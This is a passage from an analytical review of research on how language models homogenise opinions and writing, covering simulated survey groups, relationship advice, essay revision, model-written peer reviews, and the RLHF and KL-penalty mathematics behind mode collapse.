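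The simulated groups were far more uniform than the real ones. On abortion, one answer had more than 95% support in 40% of the real groups, but in 80% of the groups that GPT-4 and the largest Llama simulated. The two smaller Llama models were no more unanimous than the survey by this threshold, although their answers still varied less overall. On immigration, the figures were 30% for the survey and nearly 100% for all but the smallest model. The true differences may be larger, because the survey figures probably exaggerate real unanimity. The survey's roughly 6,500 respondents average only 16 per group, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous.

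Li and colleagues suggest that models become uniform because training rewards accuracy. Let p_i be the share of a group that holds opinion i, and q_i the probability that the model gives that opinion. The chance that the model's answer matches that of a random member of the group is

U = Σ p_i q_i.

Since the q_i sum to 1, U is a weighted average of the p_i and cannot exceed the largest of them. It reaches that maximum when the model always gives the most common opinion. In a group split 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority view matches 60% of the members, while one that answers in the group's true proportions matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. The first model scores higher on this measure even though it never gives the opinion of the other 40%. Weighted by group size, GPT-4's answers on abortion had an expected match of 49%, compared with 44% for perfectly representative answers.

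The proof is correct, but it does not establish the cause. It assumes that training rewards a single matching answer. Base models are trained to predict text using a different score, which is best when the predicted probabilities equal the real frequencies, so such an incentive would have to come from post-training. The study tested four chat models and had no base model for comparison.

A second finding suggests that the models gave each group the answer most associated with its description, and it rules out the idea that they gave everyone the national majority view. When the descriptions left out religion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama most often answered that abortion should always be a personal choice, which half of the real respondents also chose. When the descriptions included religion and Li and colleagues combined the groups in their real proportions, the most common answer was that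 the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Only 23% of the real respondents had chosen that option. In a real survey, dividing the respondents into smaller groups cannot change the total. It changed the models' total, apparently because the typical answers of each group do not add up to the views of the whole population.

Even in free text, where a model has more room to vary, it can cover many topics while representing few outlooks. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared human and model reviews of 100 books. They grouped the sentences of the human reviews into topics, then sorted whole reviews into five kinds by their mix of topics. When the prompts described different reviewers, Gemini 2.5 touched on 98% of the human topics, but its reviews of a book fell into only 1.6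 of the five kinds on average, compared with 4.9 for human reviews. No model averaged more than 2.5 kinds with any of the prompts or temperatures tested.

The researchers chose the number five, and reviews may fall into the same kind just because they are uniform in length. The star ratings are simpler evidence. Human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 stars, while the models' standard deviations ranged from about 0.4 to 1.0.

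### A test on European surveys

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are now old. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) partly tests whether newer models have the same failings. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 received a survey question, the national result and a description of a population group, and estimated the group's answers in percentages. The test covered 382 cases where a real group's answers differed from the national result by more than sampling noise.

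The models gave exactly the national figure for 14% to 20% of these differences. When they gave a different figure, it was in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time. Imam counts an answer that matches the national figure as half right, which gives overall scores of 79% to 83%. Without that credit, the models got the direction right for roughly 69% to 76% of the differences. Some of the matching answers may be due to rounding, because the models replied in whole percentages.

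This is much better than the uniformity in the Das Man study would suggest, but the task was also easier because knowing the national result provides most of the answer. Across the full set of these surveys, repeating the national result for every group would put only about 7% of responses in the wrong option. The Claude models' error on a sample of 400 group results was about 6%. Getting the direction of a difference right also doesn't show that its size is right. Imam founded the company that sells the model under test, which competes with the Claude models, so any bias would more likely have made the Claude models look worse.

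GPT-4 and Llama made the views within each group too uniform in one study, while the Claude models made some groups' views too similar to those of their country as a whole in the other. These results are compatible because a model can correctly estimate that 30% of a group disagrees with the majority and still give the majority answer every time it responds as a member of that group. A researcher who wants to measure the spread of opinion would do better to ask the model for percentages than to interview simulated individuals.

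### When advice departs from human consensus

So far the majority view has usually survived, but models depart from it when they give relationship advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) took 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where users vote on one another's replies. Four small, inexpensive models answered each post, given only its text, and the study compared their replies with the comment that had the most votes.

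The main measure is the leave ratio, which is the number of words about leaving, such as "break up" and "walk away", divided by the total number of words about leaving or staying. Words about staying include "communicate" and "work through".

| Posts | Number | Top comments | Average of the four models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| All four models saw harm | 891 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
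| At least 70% of comments favoured leaving | 153 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

The models' replies did identify the harm, using terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters did. The gap was almost as large on posts that all four models had classified as harmful. Van Nuenen calls this "recognition without authorization", because the replies identified the problem but rarely advised the person to act on it.

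The gap was widest where the community agreed most. If the models were drifting toward this community's consensus, the gap should have been narrowest there. However, van Nuenen selected those 153 posts because the comments favoured leaving, which guarantees a high human score and would widen the gap somewhat anyway. The models also responded to the seriousness of the posts. Their average rose from 0.30 to 0.46 but stayed at about half the community's level. The evidence is therefore stronger for a persistent gap than for one that grows with human certainty.

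The models' language on minor problems is further evidence that they have a default perspective of their own. The commenters used therapeutic vocabulary on some topics and almost never on others, while the models used it at a similar rate on all of them. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment proposed shares in proportion to income, while a model wrote about honouring one's boundaries around financial security. This is default collapse, which means concentrating on one perspective when the prompt specifies none. Here, the models favoured caution, reassurance and more talking.

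That cautious default may still reflect a human consensus, though not the forum's. Forum voters reward blunt verdicts from strangers who have heard only one side, and advice columnists or counsellors may well be more cautious. Van Nuenen considers safety training a plausible cause but cannot separate its effect from that of averaging many sources in the training data. Caution may also be the better advice in some cases, since the commenters cannot know whether leaving is safe or affordable.

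The models' inability to answer like forum members explains only part of the gap. When van Nuenen asked them to reply to 500 posts as a member of the forum would, the difference between how often they and the forum's members recommended leaving shrank by 38%. DeepSeek's model told one man to "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging.

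## What happens to a writer's argument and voice when a model revises it

Two large studies found that models make a writer's wording more uniform when they revise a draft, but the studies seem to disagree about what happens to the argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that models alter what writers mean, even when asked only to correct grammar. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) reports that the core content survives.

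### Writing an essay with a model at hand

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Another model classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of GPT-4o mini than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

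Random assignment does not make the heavy users comparable to the control group, because participants chose how much to use the model. The researchers counted people as light users if they reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their text and the chat transcript agreed. This gave 28 light users, including 12 who refused to let the model generate any of the essay, and 27 heavy users. The researchers sorted participants before analysing the results, so they could not choose the dividing line to suit those results. But people with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with all 45 in the control group would avoid this problem, but the reported test compares only the heavy users with the control group.

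It is also unclear how often the neutral essays misrepresented their authors, because the questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI but not views about money. One heavy user asked for the balanced thesis that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone cannot make them happy. The model had just listed ten possible angles, which may have influenced the request, and nobody knows what this person would have argued unaided.

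The loss of voice is better established, because the writers reported it themselves. Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than the control group did, and as somewhat less creative. Their essays contained half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Even so, heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group and found them about as hard to write. Light users, who mostly asked for information or advice, gave ratings and wrote essays similar to the control group's.

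### The same drafts revised by authors and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues studied revision using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. The students' own revisions are a better standard of comparison than the unrevised drafts, because any useful revision changes something.

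The models worked under five kinds of instruction.

| Name in the study | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Develop the ideas in more detail and depth |

The label "minimal" is misleading because that prompt asked for a rewrite. The last two prompts asked for new material, so large changes there are unsurprising.

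The researchers turned each version into an embedding and plotted it on the two axes along which the essays varied most. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions mostly moved them farther and in the same direction, into a region that contained no student essay. This held for all three models and with two different encoders.

Word counts also show that the models replaced much more of the text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two texts:

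½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m).

Here p and q are a word's share of all the words in each text, m is the average of p and q, and each sum runs over all the words. The result is 0 when the two texts use every word equally often. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3 against their first drafts. General revisions by Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini's scores were nearly triple the students'. The models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of each word class by less than 5%.

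Some of the shared direction may therefore be a change of register. Essays that lose pronouns and gain abstract nouns could move closer together in an embedding even if their arguments stayed the same, so checking whether the arguments changed requires reading the essays.

One student's draft opened with a car crash that had badly injured a roommate's friends. It weighed the benefits of self-driving cars but remained wary of them, partly because the student found driving calming. The student's own revision took a firmer stance, arguing that society should not popularise these cars because they would make people less attentive and eliminate jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the student's refusal to buy such a car but supported continued development and a cautious, phased introduction. It left out the calming effect of driving and blamed the crash partly on impaired judgment and a lapse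 of attention, although the student had not said what caused it.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models steered the essays toward support for self-driving cars. They give examples rather than counting the essays' conclusions before and after revision, and the examples vary. Another student argued that the cars would do more harm than good, and GPT-5 mini kept that essay broadly sceptical under all five instructions. But it softened the verdict. In the grammar version, the cars were only "likely" to be a hindrance, and only "in the near term".

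### When the instruction is only to fix grammar

A third student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the reason, deleted "perhaps" and added a condition, none of which corrected a grammatical error.

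Grammar edits moved an essay much further when the prompt included the expert's comments. The average shift on one encoder was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with the comments, and 0.012 and 0.013 without them, a drop of roughly two thirds. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request for grammar edits, and the models apparently acted on both. The abstract's claim about grammar edits refers to the version with comments.

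Without comments, grammar edits also moved the essays much less than rewrites did. On the other encoder, the shifts were 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt. A writer who asks only for grammar corrections can expect a much lighter edit. But even when the average shift is small, an edit can still change a claim, because reversing a comparison takes only a few words.

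### Model-written conference reviews

To test whether people take more care when their professional judgment is at stake, Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Detection software had classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as model-written. To compare reviews of the same papers, the researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had received both an entirely human review and an entirely model-written one. A judge model then identified up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review, choosing from a fixed list.

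| Point raised | Human reviews | Model-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Lack of clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Practical application, as a strength | 6% | 10% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Poor generalisation, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Poor scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

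The largest proportional differences are in points that few reviews raised, such as reproducibility. The difference in complaints about unclear writing matters more. Human reviewers made them more than twice as often, perhaps because a person who struggles to follow a paper knows firsthand that it is unclear.

The model-written reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 for human reviews. These averages differ by 0.3 points, or about 7%, although the abstract describes the gap as a full point and the main text describes it as 10%.

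This comparison cannot show how a model changed any particular reviewer's opinion, because there are no earlier drafts. Reviewers who have a model write the whole review may be busier or less expert than those who don't, and might have judged the papers differently anyway. The results do show that a paper's authors face somewhat different criteria depending on which kind of review they receive.

### Writing styles across 880,000 texts

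Sourati and colleagues studied style on a much larger scale, using more than 880,000 texts from seven collections. They computed five measures of complexity for each text, including the variety of its vocabulary and the average distance between grammatically linked words, and examined the variance of these measures, or how much they differ from text to text. A fall in variance means that texts are becoming more alike in complexity, which can happen even when average complexity rises, as it did over the period they studied.

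One study tracked variance in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onward. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three, though in the abstracts it had already been falling for years. The share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles, the only collection where variance dropped suddenly at the time of the release. The best-fitting delay for the stories was 20 months, which is long for a series that covers only two years after the release. The trends are consistent with growing use of models but do not establish it as the cause.

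A controlled test by Sourati and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using prompts that asked for ordinary improvements such as better grammar, clarity or flow. The statistically significant falls in variance they reported ranged from 21% to 50%. The largest was for Llama 3 rephrasing the stories, where variance fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045.

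That range excludes the cases where variance did not fall. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, their variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. GPT-3.5 rephrased a collection of student essays and left their variance almost unchanged. Rewriting usually makes texts more alike, but the effect depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of text.

### Traces of the author

Word choice carries information about the writer, and Sourati and colleagues tested how much of it remains after a model rewrites the text. They used congressional speeches, student essays, Facebook posts and other texts whose authors' traits were known from other sources. They trained classifiers to predict each trait from the original texts, then ran them on the rewritten versions. The table below gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for perfect prediction. The last column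 gives the share of the classifier's advantage over random guessing that was lost after rewriting.

| Trait | Random guessing | Original | Rewritten | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
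| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

The classifiers were not much better than guessing before the rewriting, so an average fall of 6 to 7 points is substantial. Rewriting removed between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing for most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

Some of this loss may be recoverable. The classifiers were trained on unedited text, so they may fail on rewritten text simply because it is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on rewritten text might find traces that these missed. After rewriting, the classifiers also labelled authors as older, male and Democratic more often. A uniform change in style could produce this skew even if differences between authors remained.

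The evidence on individual words is also mixed. After rewriting, the link between negative emotion words and gender largely disappeared, but their link with neuroticism persisted. Sourati and colleagues say the link between extraversion and pronouns also weakened, but its correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, enough to make it statistically insignificant.

The two studies used different models and texts, but both found that models changed the writer's voice by removing pronouns and adding positive language. Sourati and colleagues also found fewer swear words and conversational markers such as "yeah" and "um". Losing these traces helps writers who don't want to be profiled, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to sound like themselves.

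### Whether the argument survives

Sourati and colleagues claim that content survives rewriting, and their main evidence is embedding similarity. They compared each original with its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit stories for similarity of meaning, giving them an average of 2.97 out of 3.

Much of the apparent conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues comes from differences between the tasks. In the essay experiment, heavy users often had no finished draft for the model to preserve. In the revision study, the expert comments invited substantive changes, and no prompt told the models to keep the meaning. Several of Sourati and colleagues' prompts did tell the model to keep the meaning, for example by forbidding it to add or remove content, and none included outside advice. The tasks are most alike in grammar edits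 without expert comments, and there Abdulhai and colleagues also measured only small shifts.

The studies also used different standards. Sourati and colleagues asked whether a rewrite stays close to its original, while Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether it moves further than the author's own revision would, and in which direction. A rewrite can meet the first standard and still fail the second, especially if many small changes point the same way. The similarity scores also lack a baseline, such as the score for two texts that share a topic but reach opposite conclusions.

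The effect of a revision also depends on the type of text. A story about someone strapped to a chair has no thesis to reverse, but it can lose detail. When GPT-3.5 made such a passage more concise, it kept the main event but cut the distinctive details that the straps were leather, the chair was wooden and the straps held the narrator's wrists. In an opinion essay, removing a word such as "perhaps" or reversing a single comparison can change what the author is claiming.

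Sourati and colleagues conclude that ordinary rewriting keeps the core content, but Abdulhai and colleagues found large shifts when they asked for a rewrite of similar length, even without expert comments. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since Sourati and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are older than the models Abdulhai and colleagues used and may have changed the text less. Comparing the two sets of results can't settle the disagreement because the studies used different encoders and different measures of change.

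A direct test would list the claims, reasons and qualifications in each draft and check which ones the revision kept, weakened, reversed or dropped. Neither study did this. Such a test could also measure how much telling the model to preserve the author's voice helps, and how much authors restore when they edit the result themselves. The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than either study's headline. A light edit usually keeps the subject and most of the content, but it can still change a claim the author cares about.

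## Why sampling and reward training favour the typical answer

A model keeps giving the same answer when that answer is far more probable than the alternatives, or when the sampling software picks probable answers more often than the model's probabilities imply. Both can result from sharpening, which means raising probabilities to a power above one and rescaling them to sum to one. Sampling settings can sharpen the output each time the model runs, while reward training can sharpen the model itself.

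### Temperature and greedy choice

A language model computes a score z_i for each possible next token i, and the token's probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i). The temperature setting T divides every score by T before this step. Since exp(z_i/T) equals exp(z_i) raised to the power 1/T, the new probabilities are

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower temperature sharpens it, and a higher one flattens it. The table shows the formula applied to three tokens.

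| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is greedy choice, in which the software always takes the most probable token.

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose a model asked to name a tree answers just "Oak" 40% of the time and otherwise says "The" followed by one of ten equally likely trees. "Oak" is the most probable complete answer, because each of the others has a probability of only 6%. Greedy decoding would still start with "The", the more probable first token, and return one of the 6% answers.

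Low temperatures cannot explain most of the repetition that researchers have measured. Jiang and colleagues used sampling settings that allowed plenty of variation, and Janus found single tokens with probabilities above 99%. In such cases the model's probabilities are already concentrated before sampling, so the cause must lie in training.

### What reward training aims for

The reward models that RLHF fits to raters' choices usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

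1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards correspond to an even split among raters, and a gap of 0.3 corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43.

RLHF then looks for the distribution π over answers y that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the reference model π_ref, which is 0 when the two agree and grows as the model moves away from π_ref. The weight β sets the strength of this KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref.

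To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. DPO has the same optimum because its derivation starts from this formula.

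Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The final odds are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

### From a slight majority to near-total dominance

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and A's reward is higher by 0.3. Training with β = 0.1 moves the odds to exp(3), or about 20 to 1, in favour of A. Answer A then has 95% of the probability, although 57% of raters preferred it.

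In the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) is the raters' odds in favour of A. If the reference model starts from even odds, the final odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, where β is the penalty weight, just as sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T.

| Raters who prefer A | A's final share, β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
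| 51% | 51% | 53% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 66% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 79% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 94% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Narrow majorities are probably common in preference training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and people often disagree about these.

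Only the ratio of rewards to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) describes 0.001 as a common setting. With that β, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

These figures describe the optimum, and real training runs stop well short of it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on 10,000 WildChat prompts with a reward model. With two standard reinforcement learning methods, the average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The estimated number of distinct answers among ten was 4.0 before training and 3.9 or 4.0 after, and lexical diversity rose. The starting model had already been through post-training, so it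 may have lost variety earlier. Even so, the narrowing was mild compared with what the optimum implies for a small β, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to how far a particular model moves.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

So far the reward has stood for whatever raters like. Zhang and colleagues propose that part of what they like is familiarity. Psychologists have found that people tend to favour things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Typicality bias is the resulting tendency of raters to prefer familiar text when quality is equal. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

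r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The probability that a base model gives a text serves as the measure of its familiarity. If α is above 0, the more predictable of two equally useful answers earns the higher reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset where people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM-4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in predictability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.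 When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was still 0.46 to 0.49.

The effect is clear in this dataset, but its interpretation is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or grammar. Clear, grammatical answers are usually both more predictable to a language model and more helpful, so some of α may reflect real differences in quality.

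Four other preference datasets give weaker support. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,500 pairs from each with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was also the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. The lowest rate is within sampling error of 50%. The test did not control for correctness, so better answers may simply have been more probable. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets, so they are not direct evidence of human taste.

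The consequences for training follow from the optimum. Putting the biased reward into the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y))/β).

Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) is π_ref raised to the power α/β, this simplifies to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The power γ is above 1 whenever α is positive, so the bias sharpens the reference distribution. A stronger bias or a weaker KL penalty increases the effect. When answers have equal true quality, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the sharpening changes their relative probabilities. Requests for jokes and stories often have many equally good answers, so familiarity can determine which one the model gives.

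With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If three equally good answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in the reference model, their shares become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. Sampling whole answers from the reference model at a temperature of 0.15 would have the same effect.

This calculation shows the form of the effect but not its size in a real model. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are equal only for one-token answers. For 100-token answers, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the matching α is 0.0057 and γ is only about 1.06. The same three shares would then become 51%, 30% and 19%. This smaller effect is closer to the truth if raters respond to the predictability of a typical phrase rather than that of the entire text. The fitted value supports this, which implies much less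 sharpening for long answers than in the calculation that gave 97%.

More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would include their taste for conventional responses.

### When good answers earn equal rewards

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every incorrect one earns 0. No rater is involved, so typicality bias can't affect the reward, but training may still favour some correct answers over others.

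If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor in the odds formula is exp(0) = 1, so GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model gives a common correct solution 30% of the time, a rare correct solution 2% of the time, and wrong answers 68% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimum nearly eliminates the wrong answers and gives the common solution about 94% of the time and the rare one about 6%. The rare solution's share has tripled, but the common one is still 15 times as likely.

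Weakening the KL penalty doesn't help, because it only removes wrong answers more thoroughly. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability, does change the odds. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of weight η raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η), which is below 1. With η equal to β, the odds of 15 to 1 in the example would fall to about 4 to 1. But the bonus also makes low-reward answers more likely.

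A rare answer can overtake a common one if its reward is higher. The two become equally likely when

r(rare) − r(common) = β · log(π_ref(common)/π_ref(rare)).

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rare one a reward of 1. The equation predicted that the preference would switch at a β of about 0.13. As predicted, the common answer was more likely at 0.15 and the rare one at 0.10. Methods that modify rewards can deliberately create a reward gap like this.

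The reference model's odds can also override raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case in which the reference model gives one of two responses 99% of the probability and the other 1%. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the rare response. With β = 1, it would still get only about 1.5% of the final probability. With β = 0.05, it would get 97%, leaving the 40% of raters who prefer the common response underrepresented. A β of about 0.08 would reproduce the 60–40 split, but a different pair of responses would need a different value, so no single β can represent raters fairly on every prompt.

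### Mode-seeking and mass-covering training

One common explanation for mode collapse is the direction of KL divergence that reward training uses. KL divergence is not symmetric. For a target distribution p and the model's distribution π, the reverse KL is Σ π log(π/p) and the forward KL is Σ p log(p/π).

Suppose the target is split evenly between two answers, and the model gives only the first. The reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69. The missing answer adds nothing, because its term is multiplied by the model's probability of 0. The forward KL is infinite, because the missing answer's term is 0.5 · log(0.5/0). For this reason, textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". The reverse KL penalty in this example is finite but not zero, whereas *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for diffusion models, states that a model can collapse to one mode under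 reverse KL without penalty.

Base models learn by minimising forward KL, so they must give some probability to every text in their training data to avoid an infinite penalty (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). SFT also minimises forward KL (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). Reward training instead minimises the reverse KL between the model and π*, which is the sum in the rewritten objective. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) called this kind of switch, from a supervised to a reinforcement learning objective, a plausible partial cause of mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) states that reverse KL causes it.

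GX-Chen and colleagues object that the textbook contrast between forward and reverse KL depends on a model too simple to match its target. If a single bell curve approximates a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places it on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A model that can represent both peaks can bring either divergence to 0 by matching the target exactly. They argue that language models are flexible enough that the target's shape matters more than the direction of the divergence. If the target π* has one peak, a model that matches it exactly will too.

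Changing the penalty to forward KL is a separate proposal, because it changes the target itself. The penalty becomes β Σ π_ref(y) log(π_ref(y)/π(y)), and the optimum for answers that the reference model can produce is

β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep the reference model's odds, so this penalty doesn't help rare good answers to catch up either.

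When rewards differ, however, the forward penalty concentrates probability much less than the usual penalty does. In the earlier example with even odds, a reward gap of 0.3 and β = 0.1, it gives shares of 86% and 14%, compared with 95% and 5% for the usual penalty. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the odds are about 200 to 1 instead of more than 10^43 to 1. The less likely answer is then rare with either penalty, but a user could expect to see it only with the forward one. The choice of penalty can therefore matter a great deal, although GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a forward penalty does not guarantee variety.

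Experiments also suggest that the direction of the KL penalty has some effect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a small Qwen model on mathematics. The paper suggests this is because forward KL kept entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, higher than is useful for such problems. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), forward KL preserves more variety but leaves more probability on poor answers.

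The textbook contrast should be most useful in distillation, where a smaller student model imitates a larger teacher and often cannot match it. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that reverse KL generally makes the student's distribution narrower than the teacher's. Its theory predicts that the student's distribution becomes wider instead if the gap between the two models is too large, but its experiments with language models showed no such widening on average.

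Forward KL pulls a model toward the level of variety in its training examples, so it can make the model either more or less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and that SFT can bring both closer to it.

### Whether maximising reward causes collapse by itself

The optimum depends on the KL penalty, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that the reward term causes collapse when it is maximised alone. Without a penalty, a model maximises the objective by giving probability only to the answers with the highest reward, and any division of probability among those answers scores equally well.

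Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training will not leave this division alone. They consider a simplified model with one adjustable score z_i for each complete answer, whose probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i). The average reward is r̄ = Σ p_j r_j. Following the gradient of this average changes each score at the rate

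p_i · (r_i − r̄).

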